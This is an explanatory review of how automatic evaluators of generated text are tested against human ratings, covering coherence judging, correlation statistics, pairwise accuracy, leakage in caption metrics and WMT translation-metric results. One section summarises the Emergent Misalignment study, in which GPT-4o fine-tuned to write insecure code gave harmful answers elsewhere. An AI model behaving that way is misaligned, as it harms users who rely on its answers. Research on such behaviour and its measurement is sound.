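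Few human ratings of long documents are available for testing evaluators. In *Hacking Generative Perplexity* (2026), people compared 35-word openings, while the language-model judges scored texts of 1,024 tokens. The researchers concede that their human ratings cannot capture long-range coherence. Agreement between these people and the judges would be some evidence that the judges can assess fluency, but very little evidence that they can assess coherence across a long document.

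Researchers often compare text generators by perplexity, which measures how unpredictable a text is to a language model. *Rethinking the Roles of Diffusion and Decoding* (2026) reports that a new generator had an advantage in perplexity but not in judged coherence. The researchers showed a judge each pair of texts in both orders and discarded verdicts that changed with the order. With Qwen2.5-32B as the judge, real text won 99% to 100% of the remaining comparisons against every generator tested. Results so close to 100% can show that all the generators fall short of real text, but they provide almost no basis for ranking the generators.

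*LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) describes an experiment in which human stories were less predictable than stories from language models but scored higher on a combined coherence metric. Probability is therefore a poor guide for comparing different texts, because it would reward predictable writing. It is a reasonable guide in the shuffle test, where both versions contain the same sentences.

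### Coherence or general quality?

Coherent texts also tend to be fluent, so an evaluator's scores for coherence and fluency would correlate even if it measured both perfectly. But if they correlate much more strongly than people's scores for the same texts, the evaluator may be confusing the two. Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, found this pattern when they prompted GPT-3.5 to rate SummEval's summaries.

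They then ran a more direct test, damaging one quality of a text at a time and measuring how much each of GPT-3.5's scores fell.

| Damage | Should coherence fall? | Average fall in coherence score |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences in the wrong order | Yes | 0.15 |
| Wrong connecting words, such as "therefore" | Yes | 0.05 |
| Spelling mistakes | No | 1.16 |
| Facts that conflict with the source | No | 2.91 |

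GPT-3.5's coherence score barely responded to incoherence but was very sensitive to factual errors. GPT-4 was better at detecting damage to the quality being scored, but worse at ignoring other damage. Prometheus was the worst at both. Telling a model to consider only the named quality helped slightly and inconsistently.

Newer judges show a related problem. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) examines 12 judges of student essays for halo, which is the tendency of an overall impression to affect the score for every separate trait. After removing the effect of real differences in quality between essays, the researchers found that a judge's scores for different traits still had an average correlation of 0.26. Trained human raters had almost no halo on one set of essays and about as much as the judges on another.

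Similar training data can also make a model's scores for two qualities hard to distinguish. Zhong and colleagues trained a separate version of UniEval for each quality and compared every version's scores with experts' coherence ratings. The correlation was 0.546 for the coherence version and 0.543 for the relevance version. Their software had created incoherent summaries by replacing one sentence and irrelevant summaries by replacing several, so the two versions learned from nearly the same kind of error. The correlation for the consistency version was only 0.176, which shows that UniEval's scores do not all reflect one general impression of quality.

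Another study, *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026), offers very weak evidence that a judge's coherence score can track overall quality better than coherence. The score had a correlation of 0.67 with people's overall ratings and 0.36 with their coherence ratings, but neither figure is statistically distinguishable from zero.

*Coherence-Aware Distributional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text Generation* (2026) presents CHORD, which compares a language model's internal representations of two collections of text. Its developers accept that these representations can also reflect properties other than coherence, so they call the method coherence-aware rather than coherence-only. CHORD can compare generators, but it does not identify which texts are incoherent or why.

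### What sentence averages lose

A simple way to score a long text is to score each sentence and take the average:

S = (1/n) Σ f(xᵢ)

where f(xᵢ) is the score of sentence i and n is the number of sentences. Changing the order of the sentences does not change the sum, so this score is the same for both versions of the news item. No improvement to f can fix that as long as f sees one sentence at a time.

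UniEval averages over sentences for fluency and consistency, which mostly concern one sentence at a time, but it scores coherence on the whole text.

Showing the evaluator the earlier sentences as context helps, but averaging the sentence scores can still hide a serious fault. Suppose a character dies in sentence 5 of a 40-sentence story and orders dinner in sentence 35. An evaluator that detects the contradiction might give sentence 35 a score of 0 and every other sentence a 1. The story would then average 0.975, although most readers would find it absurd.

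Taking the lowest sentence score instead would catch the contradiction, but it would make the story's score more sensitive to the evaluator's mistakes. If the evaluator wrongly gives a very low score to 2% of good sentences, independently each time, then about 55% of faultless 40-sentence stories (1 − 0.98⁴⁰) will receive at least one such score.

Translation has the same difficulty. A system that works sentence by sentence may translate a name or technical term in two ways, each acceptable on its own. WMT now gives evaluators segments of several sentences and asks them to judge quality in the context of the document, even when marking errors in single words.

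A single score for a whole text doesn't show where the text goes wrong. Kartáč and colleagues had language models list errors, but found that the lists tended to be too long for long stories, so they limited each list to the eight most severe errors. *Rethinking the Roles of Diffusion and Decoding* uses a judge to assess words 1 to 300, words 300 to 600 and the whole document separately, which can show whether coherence declines as a text goes on.

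### Coherence thresholds in model experiments

Researchers who alter a language model often use coherence scores to exclude broken answers. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with undisclosed security flaws and found that it then gave harmful answers to some unrelated questions. A GPT-4o judge scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values and for coherence. The researchers discarded answers with a coherence score below 50 and counted the remaining answers as misaligned if their alignment score was below 30. They chose both thresholds by reading answers, not by measuring the judge's agreement with independent raters.

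Excluding broken answers makes sense, because a string of nonsense reveals little about a model's values. But the filter can move the result in either direction. Suppose an altered model gives 100 answers, 40 of them harmful, and the judge discards 30:

| Discarded answers | Harmful answers kept | Harmless answers kept | Share harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 60 | 40% |
| 20 harmful, 10 harmless | 20 | 50 | 29% |
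| 5 harmful, 25 harmless | 35 | 35 | 50% |

The first kind of filtering could happen if the judge rates an outrageous but clear answer as incoherent. This is plausible because Hu and colleagues found that factual conflicts lowered GPT-3.5's coherence scores far more than disorder did. Instructions to ignore an answer's content might not fully prevent it.

The filter can also distort comparisons between models. If one model produces many more broken answers than another, the filter leaves a different kind of sample from each. The same problem arises with steering, in which researchers add a vector to a model's internal state to strengthen a trait. Strong steering can also damage the model's writing, so the choice of coherence threshold may determine which steering strength appears to work best.

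Researchers can check for these effects with little effort. They can report how many answers they discarded from each model and repeat the analysis at several thresholds. They can also ask people to rate a sample of answers from both sides of the cut-off, without telling them which model wrote each one.

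## Measuring agreement with human raters

To find out how far they can trust an evaluator, developers have it score outputs that people have also rated, then compare the two sets of scores. Researchers call this meta-evaluation. A sound test has five steps:

1. Hold out whole sources, so that all the outputs for one input are either in the training set or in the test set. An evaluator trained on nine translations of a sentence has already learned roughly how hard the sentence is, which makes the tenth an easy test.
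2. Hold out whole generators. Otherwise the evaluator can learn to recognise a system's style and predict that system's usual score.
3. Hold out raters, because agreement with the people who supplied the training ratings may partly reflect their habits.
4. Choose a statistic that fits the use.
5. Give an uncertainty interval for the result.

Holding out sources, generators and raters all at once leaves much of the data unused. If every rater scored every output and a developer sets aside a fifth of the sources, generators and raters, only 0.8% of the ratings (0.2³) are new in all three respects, and 51% (0.8³) remain for training. Collecting a separate test set is usually simpler.

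| Use of the scores | What the test should measure | Statistic |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing generators | Whether the evaluator prefers the same generator as people, with similar confidence | Soft pairwise accuracy |
| Picking one of several outputs for an input | Whether it prefers the same output as people | Pairwise accuracy within each source |
| Accepting or rejecting single outputs | Whether the score itself is right | Average error, and wrong decisions at the threshold |

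### Pearson, Spearman and Kendall

Most published results are correlations, and there are three common kinds. Let hᵢ be the human score of item i and sᵢ the evaluator's score, with averages h̄ and s̄. Pearson's correlation is

r = Σ(hᵢ − h̄)(sᵢ − s̄) / √(Σ(hᵢ − h̄)² × Σ(sᵢ − s̄)²)

It equals 1 when the points lie exactly on a rising straight line. Spearman's correlation, ρ, applies the same formula to ranks instead of scores, so it equals 1 whenever the two orders match. Kendall's tau looks at every pair of items. If C is the number of pairs that the evaluator puts in the same order as people, and D the number it puts in the opposite order, then without ties

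τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

The three can differ greatly on the same data. Here are made-up average scores for five translation systems:

| System | People | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| A | 83 | 80 |
| B | 82 | 81 |
| C | 81 | 82 |
| D | 80 | 83 |
| E | 20 | 20 |

The evaluator puts the four good systems in exactly the wrong order. Pearson's correlation is still 0.997, because system E is so far from the others that it almost determines the fitted line by itself. Spearman's correlation is 0 and Kendall's is −0.2. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020), in *Tangled up in BLEU*, found that outlying systems distort real results in the same way.

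WMT has changed its statistic for comparing systems several times. It used Spearman's correlation until 2013, then switched to Pearson's because Spearman's penalises swapping two nearly equal systems as heavily as swapping two very different ones. In 2021 it adopted pairwise accuracy, partly because of the outlier problem, but pairwise accuracy also penalises both kinds of swap equally.

### Pairwise accuracy and ties

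Pairwise accuracy is C / (C + D), the share of pairs that the model ranks in the same order as the human raters. It carries the same information as Kendall's tau, since τ = 2 × accuracy − 1. An accuracy of 80% corresponds to a tau of 0.6.

Averages over a whole test set almost never tie, but single outputs often do, for instance when two translations are both free of errors. Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023), in *Ties Matter*, showed that the existing versions of Kendall's tau handle ties poorly and that developers could sometimes exploit this to raise their scores. Their alternative gives credit for predicting ties:

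accuracy = (C + T) / all pairs

where T is the number of pairs that both people and the evaluator tie. Many evaluators compute scores to several decimal places and hardly ever produce an exact tie. Tie calibration therefore treats two scores as equal if they differ by no more than a threshold, and chooses the threshold that gives the highest accuracy.

Suppose people rate three translations of a sentence 90, 90 and 70, and the evaluator scores them 0.82, 0.80 and 0.60. With no threshold for ties, the evaluator gets two of the three pairs right. A threshold of 0.05 makes the first two scores a tie, so the evaluator gets all three pairs right. A threshold of 0.25 makes every pair a tie, so it gets only one right.

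When ties are counted, random guessing scores below 50%. In the 2025 WMT contest, Lavie and colleagues included an evaluator that saw only the source text, so it gave every translation of that text the same score. It was right on 19% of pairs, which must be the share that human raters tied. Picking a winner at random in every pair would be right on half of the remaining 81%, or about 40% of all pairs. GPT-4.1's 49% in that contest was therefore poor but better than chance.

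In *Guardians of the Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation*, Perrella, Proietti and colleagues (2024) object to choosing the threshold on the test set. They found that WMT's procedure favoured evaluators with continuous scores over those whose scores are limited to a few whole numbers. Choosing the threshold on other data would be fairer, but Deutsch and colleagues found that a threshold chosen on one dataset often does not suit another.

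### Soft pairwise accuracy

Human ratings may show clearly that one system is better than another, or they may leave it in doubt. Pairwise accuracy treats both cases alike. Thompson, Mathur and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics*, proposed soft pairwise accuracy (SPA) instead, and WMT adopted it that year. For each pair of systems, it computes

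1 − |p(human) − p(evaluator)|

and then averages over all pairs. Each p is a p-value from a paired permutation test, which works as follows:

1. For each source sentence, software either swaps the two systems' scores or leaves them alone, at random.
2. It recomputes the difference between the systems' average scores.
3. It repeats this 1,000 times. The p-value is the share of repeats in which the difference is at least as large as the real one.

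If the first system leads by 10 points and random swaps produce such a lead only 1% of the time, p is 0.01, which is strong evidence that the first system is better. A p of 0.99 is equally strong evidence for the second system, and a p of 0.5 means that the scores do not separate them. Here are three made-up pairs:

| Pair of systems | p, human | p, evaluator | Pairwise accuracy | SPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
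| A and B | 0.02 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.92 |
| C and D | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0 | 0.90 |
| E and F | 0.40 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.61 |
| Average | | | 0.67 | 0.81 |

The evaluator's score drops only a little on systems C and D, which people could hardly tell apart. It drops more on E and F, where the evaluator picks the same system as people do but with far more confidence.

SPA also makes finer distinctions between evaluators. On WMT's 2022 English-to-German data, 21 evaluators had 11 different pairwise accuracies, while SPA gave each a different value. Across six datasets, SPA produced 31% more statistically significant differences than pairwise accuracy. Lavie and colleagues computed both measures for the 2025 contest. The two values differed by no more than 0.033 for any evaluator, but SPA separated the evaluators into 20 distinguishable groups, while pairwise accuracy separated them into 10.

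Finding more differences between evaluators is useful only if those differences are real, and Thompson and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows the true ranking of evaluators. SPA also takes the confidence of the human ratings as its target, although that confidence depends on how many ratings the organisers could afford. An evaluator whose scores are more consistent than the human ratings may therefore lose credit for favouring system E over F with more confidence, even if E really is better.

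### Grouping by source

When a test set contains several outputs for each source, the result depends on which outputs the statistic compares. Suppose two systems each translate two sources:

| Output | Human score | Evaluator score |
|---|---|---|
| Source A, system 1 | 90 | 0.8 |
| Source A, system 2 | 80 | 0.9 |
| Source B, system 1 | 40 | 0.3 |
| Source B, system 2 | 30 | 0.4 |

The averages are 60 and 0.6. In Pearson's formula, each of the four products in the numerator is 6 (for the first row, 30 × 0.2), so they add up to 24. The denominator is √(2,600 × 0.26) = 26. The pooled correlation is therefore 24/26 = 0.92, even though the evaluator gives the worse translation of each source the higher score. The correlation is high only because the evaluator gives lower scores to translations of source B, which is harder to translate.

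Computing the correlation separately for each source and averaging gives −1. Computing it separately for each system gives 1, even though the evaluator ranks the two systems in the wrong order. People give system 1 an average of 65 and system 2 an average of 55, while the evaluator gives them 0.55 and 0.65.

Perrella and colleagues argue that pooling favours learned evaluators because they can learn such patterns from their training ratings. For example, an evaluator might mark down every translation that contains many names. If sentences with many names are harder to translate, this raises the pooled correlation, but it doesn't help the evaluator compare translations of the same sentence, which should all contain the same names. In the Chinese-to-English results from WMT's 2023 contest, GEMBA-MQM, a judge based on GPT-4 that its developers had not trained on ratings, came seventh with pooling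 and joint first with grouping by source.

WMT's organisers pooled all translations in 2021 and 2023, arguing in 2021 that grouping them by source gives only a partial view. Their argument was reasonable, because only a pooled statistic tests whether an evaluator can tell good outputs from bad ones regardless of the source, as a company must when it decides what to publish. But a pooled statistic is a poor measure of how well an evaluator chooses between outputs for the same source, and by 2025 WMT was grouping by source.

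Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score answers to 5,000 chatbot prompts from 0 to 100, with four answers per prompt. Pooled across all prompts, its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with a set of reference scores. The correlation fell to 0.27 after Landesberg subtracted each prompt's average from both sets. Differences between prompts made up 74% of the variance in GPT-5's scores and 81% in the reference scores. Given these shares and the 0.27 correlation, about 0.06 of the 0.47 came from agreement about answers to the same prompt.

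For this use, Landesberg recommends measuring how much of the possible gain the evaluator delivers:

recovery = (quality of the evaluator's picks − quality of random picks) / (quality of the best answers − quality of random picks)

GPT-5's recovery was 21%. It gave both answers the same score in 67% of pairs, which often left the choice to chance. When it compared two answers directly on a separate set of 7,000 pairs, recovery rose to 61%, though 500 of those pairs were very easy. The reference scores came with the dataset, and Landesberg did not check them against users' votes. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the effect of grouping than about how well GPT-5 agrees with people.

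### Outputs of similar quality

An evaluator's correlation also depends on how much the outputs vary in quality. Suppose its score is the true quality plus a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. If σ is the standard deviation of true quality in the test set, the correlation between score and quality is

σ / √(σ² + 10²)

With outputs of very mixed quality, say σ = 20, the correlation is 0.89. With outputs from only the best systems, say σ = 5, it is 0.45. The evaluator's errors are the same size in both cases, but the differences in quality are smaller in the second, which statisticians call range restriction.

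Mathur and colleagues report that in WMT's 2019 results, the leading metrics had correlations as high as 0.9 with human scores across all systems, but much lower ones among the best few. Some were negative among the best four. Range restriction can pull a correlation towards zero but cannot make it negative. Chance can easily make it negative when there are only four systems, and so can a metric's bias against the best ones.

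Correlations from different test sets are therefore not directly comparable. Reporting the standard deviation of the human scores with each correlation would help readers see whether the test set was easy.

### The right order at the wrong level

An evaluator's scores can correlate highly with human ratings and still be too high or too low for a fixed threshold. Correlation formulas either subtract the average and divide by the spread or use only the order of the scores, so an evaluator can have a correlation of 1 with people while every score is 30 points too low.

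In *Can Automatic Metrics Assess High-Quality Translations?*, Agrawal, Farinhas and colleagues (2024) tested whether metrics could identify translations in which annotators had marked no errors. The metrics often overestimated or underestimated quality.

A developer who plans to accept or reject outputs using an evaluator's scores should report both the average error (evaluator minus human) and the average size of the error regardless of sign. The average error can be zero even if the evaluator overrates bad outputs and underrates good ones. To detect this, the developer can group the outputs by evaluator score and compare the average human and evaluator scores in each group. The most direct test is to apply the planned threshold and count how many bad outputs it accepts and how many good ones it rejects.

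### Intervals and significance tests

A correlation from a small test set is very uncertain. The standard approximate 95% confidence interval for Pearson's correlation is calculated by converting r to z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), taking z ± 1.96/√(n − 3), where n is the number of systems or outputs, and converting both endpoints back to correlations. The interval runs from 0.62 to 0.98 for a correlation of 0.9 across ten systems, and from 0.34 to 0.63 for a correlation of 0.5 across 100 outputs.

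This formula assumes that items are independent, but outputs for the same source are not. Bootstrapping by source avoids this problem. Software draws sources at random, with replacement, until it has as many as the original test set, keeps all the outputs for each, and recomputes the statistic. It repeats this thousands of times and reports the middle 95% of the results as the interval. Landesberg used this method to compute an interval of 0.23 to 0.30 for the correlation within prompts. Such an interval applies only to the generators in the test, because resampling sources does not account for the choice of generators.

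Comparing two evaluators requires a confidence interval for the difference between their results. Their separate intervals can overlap widely even when one evaluator does better on nearly every draw of sources, because an easy draw raises both results. The usual method is to compute the difference on each draw and check whether the interval for the difference includes zero.

Comparing many evaluators produces false positives. If 33 equally good evaluators are compared in pairs, there are 528 tests, and at the 5% level about 26 would show a significant difference by chance. Holm's procedure corrects for this by comparing the smallest p-value with 0.05/528, the next with 0.05/527 and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold.

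WMT presents its significance tests as ranks. It goes through the evaluators from best to worst, giving each one rank 1 until it reaches an evaluator that differs significantly from at least one above it. That evaluator starts rank 2. Lavie and colleagues warn that this can put two statistically indistinguishable evaluators in different ranks.

### Duplicates in image-caption tests

These statistics mean little if the evaluator was trained on the test ratings. In *Do learned image captioning metrics generalize?*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) audited Polaris, Nebula and Spica, three collections of human ratings for image captions. Each collection has its own training and test sets. Developers used the collections to train the evaluators Polos, DENEB and Pearl, respectively.

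Zhang and colleagues counted a test item as a duplicate if the same image appeared in a training set with exactly the same caption. They matched images by hash, a short code computed only from an image's pixels, rather than by file name, because Spica gives many images two identifiers. They then repeated the search with a looser rule that also caught re-saved photographs and captions that differed by a character or two. Under the looser rule, the large overlaps grew by less than one percentage point.

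Each collection's training set had almost no overlap with its own test set, but there was a lot of overlap between collections. Spica's training set contained 68.4% of the ratings in Polaris's test set, and Nebula's contained 50.2%. Polaris's training set contained 43.3% of Spica's test set. Nearly all the duplicates had the same human scores in both sets.

To measure the effect, Zhang and colleagues retrained Pearl without the duplicates. Its Kendall's tau on Polaris, multiplied by 100, fell from 61.3 to 57.6. Removing data can weaken any model, so they also looked at where the loss occurred:

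| Polaris test items | Pearl's gain from the full training set |
|---|---|
| Duplicates of training items | 6.4 points |
| Images absent from the training set | 1.2 points |

As a further check, they removed the same number of similar training items but kept the duplicates. Pearl kept its full advantage on the duplicated test items. The advantage also grew with each pass through the training data, from 2.5 points to 10.4, while results on the other items hardly changed. These results are strong evidence that Pearl had memorised test ratings.

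Duplicates raised DENEB's score by less than one point, even though half of Polaris's test ratings were in its training data. One reason is that DENEB's training set, Nebula, stores a single average rating for each caption, while Spica stores every rating separately, so Pearl was trained on each duplicated caption about six times per pass. The effect also depends on the model. When Zhang and colleagues trained simpler evaluators on Spica, duplicates raised a linear model's result on Polaris by 2 points and a small neural network's by 8. Finding duplicates therefore doesn't alone show how much they inflated a particular score.

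These evaluators were tested on sets with almost no overlap in the papers that introduced them, so the main results still hold. The duplicates distort comparisons across collections. Pearl would have ranked first among 33 metrics on Polaris with the duplicates in its training data, but it ranked twelfth once they were removed. The same risk exists in other fields, since new collections of ratings often reuse material from old ones.

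### What very bad captions do to the statistic

About a quarter of the ratings in Polaris's test set are the lowest possible, mostly for captions that do not belong to the image. On Flickr8k-CF, an older test set, the share is 88%. Kendall's tau gives credit both for spotting these captions and for ranking the rest. Zhang and colleagues separated the two exactly:

τ = a × (2 × AUC − 1) + b × τ(rest)

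AUC is the probability that the evaluator scores a randomly chosen lowest-rated caption below a randomly chosen higher-rated one. τ(rest) is Kendall's tau among the higher-rated captions. The weights a and b depend only on the mix of human scores. On Polaris they are about 0.45 and 0.55.

Recent evaluators separate unacceptable captions from acceptable ones on Polaris with an AUC of about 0.96. An evaluator with that AUC would have a tau of about 0.42 even if it ordered the acceptable captions at random. The best metrics reach a tau of about 0.6, so roughly 70% of it comes from recognising unacceptable captions. This task is easy even without the image, since comparing a caption's wording with its closest reference separated captions whose only rating was the lowest from all the others with an AUC of 0.98.

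Leaving out the lowest-rated captions can change how metrics rank. CLIP-S, which compares a caption with the image without references, agrees with human raters better than a single-word version of BLEU does across all the captions in the three recent test sets, but worse on the acceptable captions alone.

The same test sets also distinguish poorly between good evaluators. Only one of nine comparisons among Polos, DENEB and Pearl on the three recent sets found a statistically significant difference. Polaris has 26,122 test ratings but only 539 pairs of captions for the same image with different human scores, so it provides little data for testing whether an evaluator prefers the caption that humans scored higher.

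After removing duplicates, Zhang and colleagues found that prompted judges with access to the references came first on all three recent sets. A linear model fitted to the outputs of existing text and image encoders came fourth, ahead of Polos, DENEB and Pearl. Leakage could have helped the judges too, since nobody can check whether their pretraining data included these images and references, though they are less likely to have seen the human scores.

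### Do published correlations justify general use?

Oliva, Correia and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Illusion of a Perfect Metric* that good results in two papers do not show which metric is better, because developers test each new metric on different tasks and datasets, with different statistics and with ratings of varying quality. Later tests of the metrics often disagree. In one study of news summaries, the version of ROUGE that counts single words agreed least with human ratings, and the version that counts four-word sequences agreed most. Another study, on a different dataset, found that the single-word version agreed most.

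Oliva and colleagues identify several reasons for such conflicts, including the dataset, the quality of the systems, the expertise of the raters and the aspect of quality that people judged. They report that newer prompted judges agree with people more, but still inconsistently. They conclude that developers should choose metrics for a specific task instead of looking for one that works for every task.

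Much of their evidence concerns overlap metrics, so it is weaker against learned evaluators. A drop in correlation also does not prove that an evaluator has become less accurate, since range restriction and noisy ratings can lower the correlation while the evaluator's errors stay the same size. Still, if the correlation depends on the test set as well as the evaluator, a published figure from someone else's test set is a poor guide to how well the evaluator will agree with human raters on a developer's own outputs.

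An evaluator can be useful without working everywhere. Deviyani and Diaz (2025) propose measuring an evaluator's accuracy on the kind of outputs it will judge. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) uses a small number of human ratings to correct the evaluator's scores instead of replacing human raters with it. Suppose people rate two systems on 100 inputs and score the first 4 points higher on average. The evaluator scores it 7 points higher on the same inputs and 6 points higher on 10,000 others. It overstated the gap by 3 points on the inputs people rated, so the corrected estimate is 6 − 3 = 3 points.

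This estimate is unbiased even if the evaluator is biased, provided that the rated inputs are a random sample. WMT's 2025 ratings would not meet this condition, because the organisers chose the texts that systems had translated most differently. The full method also gives less weight to a less informative evaluator.

Gao and colleagues derive a new agreement statistic from this method. For each pair of systems, they correlate the human score differences with the evaluator's score differences across inputs, square the result, and average over all pairs. When unrated inputs are plentiful, this average is approximately the share of human ratings that developers can skip without losing precision. With a correlation of 0.63, they can skip about 40% of the ratings, but with a correlation of 0.3, only 9%. The method still requires some human ratings.

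## How closely current evaluators agree with people

In 2025, WMT tested 48 evaluators on the same translations in 16 language pairs. Nine were established baselines such as BLEU and COMET-22, twelve were general language models that the organisers (Lavie and colleagues) prompted, and developers entered the rest. Each language pair had about 20 translation systems to compare. The material was harder than in earlier years because software picked source texts that it predicted would be difficult to translate, and most segments were as long as a paragraph.

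The table gives averages for the 14 language pairs that had references. "Systems" is soft pairwise accuracy. "Single translations" is how often the evaluator ordered two translations of the same text as people did, counting ties. Picking a winner at random in every pair would score about 0.40 on this measure.

| Evaluator | Kind | Sees a reference? | Systems | Single translations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
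| GPT-4.1 | Prompted judge | No | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| TASER-Ref | Prompted judge (OpenAI's o3) | Yes | 0.846 | 0.549 |
| Claude 4 | Prompted judge | No | 0.833 | 0.352 |
| GEMBA-v2 | Prompted judge (GPT-4.1 mini) | No | 0.811 | 0.533 |
| YiSi-1 | Embedding similarity | Yes | 0.791 | 0.558 |
| chrF | Overlap metric | Yes | 0.789 | 0.554 |
| BLEU | Overlap metric | Yes | 0.770 | 0.543 |
| MetricX-25 | Learned evaluator | Unclear | 0.711 | 0.530 |
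| COMET-22 | Learned evaluator | Yes | 0.709 | 0.539 |
| Sentinel-cand | Learned, sees only the translation | No | 0.572 | 0.494 |
| CometKiwi | Learned evaluator | No | 0.526 | 0.484 |

Prompted judges were best at comparing systems, and the learned evaluators did worse than BLEU, a formula from 2002. The older reference-based metrics came first on single translations, although YiSi-1 led COMET-22 by less than two points. The most worrying result was that CometKiwi did worse on both measures than Sentinel-cand, which the organisers included as a check. Sentinel-cand is given neither the source nor a reference, so it can't measure whether a translation is accurate.

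Claude 4 compares systems well but does worse than random guessing on single translations, probably because it gave many translations the same score. People rated only about a fifth of the pairs as ties, and tie calibration can create ties but can't break them. GEMBA-v2 avoids this problem by scoring each translation ten times and combining the results. It did better on single translations than GPT-4.1, even though it uses a smaller version of the same model. The prompts also differed, but much of the prompted judges' weakness on single translations probably comes from coarse scores rather than poor judgement.

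Some of it also comes from the missing reference. The version of TASER with references scored 0.549 on single translations, against 0.499 for the version without them. On systems, the difference was only about one point.

### Why the old formulas did so well

Evaluators trained on ratings had beaten the formulas in most recent contests. Lavie and colleagues call the 2025 result surprising and suggest it may be due to difficult sources, longer and therefore fewer segments, and a wider range of languages and translation quality.

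Fewer segments make every evaluator's result noisier, but that shouldn't favour formulas over learned evaluators across 14 language pairs. A wider range of quality makes systems easier to tell apart, which could explain why BLEU did well, but not why it did better than COMET-22.

Length is a more plausible cause, because WMT's segments were single sentences until 2024 and the learned evaluators had been trained mostly on those. Two teams tried to avoid the problem by splitting the long texts into sentences and scoring these separately. One of their evaluators, SEGALE-QE, which was built on MetricX, scored 0.654 on systems and 0.509 on single translations, worse than MetricX-25 did on whole segments. This suggests that length is not the whole problem, but it doesn't rule length out, because splitting and aligning texts introduces errors of its own.

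Tuning translation systems for automatic metrics explains more of the gap between COMET-22 and GPT-4.1 in agreement with human ratings. Excluding the systems likely to have been tuned this way halves that gap and brings COMET-22 level with BLEU.

The formulas also depend heavily on good references. In five language pairs, human raters ranked the reference above every machine translation. In three others (English to Russian, English to Chinese and Czech to German), they ranked it near the middle. Lavie and colleagues compared each evaluator's average agreement with human raters on systems in the two groups. Agreement was lower in the group with weaker references, by 0.163 for YiSi-1, 0.151 for BLEU, 0.043 for COMET-22 and 0.030 for GPT-4.1. The groups also differ in language, but the five evaluators with the largest drops were all baselines that compare a translation with its reference and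 are not trained on ratings.

A company translating new text has no reference at all. English to Italian and English to Maasai come closest to this situation, because evaluators had to score both without references:

| Evaluator | Systems | Single translations |
|---|---|---|
| GEMBA-v2 | 0.764 | 0.512 |
| TASER-Ref | 0.738 | 0.528 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.725 | 0.496 |
| MetricX-25 | 0.583 | 0.514 |
| CometKiwi | 0.517 | 0.485 |

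On these two language pairs, MetricX-25 is about level with GEMBA-v2 and slightly behind TASER-Ref at evaluating single translations, but far behind both at evaluating systems. Two pairs are too few for firm conclusions, though they do show that the formulas' success in 2025 is weak evidence of how well they work in live use.

### How big a lead people would confirm

Developers can't judge a particular gain, such as two more points of BLEU, from agreement figures alone. Lavie and colleagues compared pairs of systems in all 14 language pairs with references. They estimated how far ahead one system must be for an 80% chance that the difference is statistically significant, first in the evaluator's scores and then in the human scores.

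| Evaluator | Lead needed, evaluator's own scores | Lead needed, human scores |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.87 | 3.0 |
| chrF | 0.66 | 2.8 |
| COMET-22 | 0.0041 | 0.017 |
| MetricX-25 | 0.64 | 2.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.5 | 6.1 |

The lead needed for human raters to detect a difference is three to five times the lead needed to show a real difference in the metric's scores. A new version that gains 0.01 on COMET-22 has therefore very probably made a real difference to its COMET-22 score, but quite possibly not one that human raters would detect. The exact values depend on the size of the test set and the number of human ratings, so Lavie and colleagues offer them as a guide to intuition, not a replacement for significance tests or human evaluation.

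Speech evaluators have a similar problem. *How Reliable Are Predicted MOS for Reproducing Human System-Level Preferences* (2026) examines models that predict the mean opinion score, which is the average rating listeners give a recording. The recordings came from systems that clean up noisy speech. For every pair of systems, the researchers compared the win, loss or tie in the listeners' ratings with the result in the model's predictions. The models reversed a win or a loss in at most 7.6% of pairs. But in 21% to 40% of pairs, there was a tie in one set of results and a winner in the other. More often, the tie was in the listeners' ratings. Some of those ties might have become differences with more listeners, so the 21% to 40% range may overstate the models' errors.

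### The 2026 contest

WMT's organisers presented their 2026 findings at the end of October. Their paper is subtitled "Compact Open Models are Competitive Quality Evaluators", according to the conference programme in Machine Translate's *WMT26*. If that claim is right, a team may no longer need a large commercial model to evaluate quality well.

The 2026 contest covered 21 language pairs, including some with Kazakh, Northern Sámi and two minority languages of Italy, Ladin and Ligurian. Annotators used contrastive ESA with three translations on the screen (WMT, 2026). The references were corrected or selected machine translations, so they share wording with the output of the systems that produced them, and an overlap metric could favour those systems as a result.

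*In the Blind* (2026) reports a human evaluation in which 383 annotators rated 48 systems and marked 561,481 errors. Only 19% of the combinations of segment and system had more than one annotation, so for most translations, evaluators are compared with one person's judgment. In 2025, every translation rated with ESA had two annotations.

Evaluators usually score one translation at a time, even when the human raters see several. In *PEAR*, Proietti, Grundkiewicz and Post trained an evaluator to compare two translations of the same text and predict which is better and by how much. It learns from differences between human scores, and training also encourages its prediction to change sign when the translations are swapped. On WMT's 2024 data, it beat evaluators that scored translations one at a time but were otherwise closely matched. Direct comparison therefore seems to help learned evaluators,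 as it helped GPT-5 choose between chatbot answers in Landesberg's experiment.

Developers who entered the contest now use prompts in different ways. Garland and Berger asked GPT-5.4 for only a score, with reasoning turned off and up to 20 segments in each request. They discarded any prompt that did no better than CometKiwi or xCOMET on older data. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* prompts GPT-4.1 mini three times. One pass compares the translation with its source to find errors of meaning. Another proofreads the translation without the source. The third checks the whole translated document for names or terms that change within it.

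The third pass changed 10% of the scores but did not change the overall ranking of the systems. The FACET paper attributes this limited effect to the model's difficulty keeping track of names and terms over a long document, and does not conclude that consistency is unimportant.

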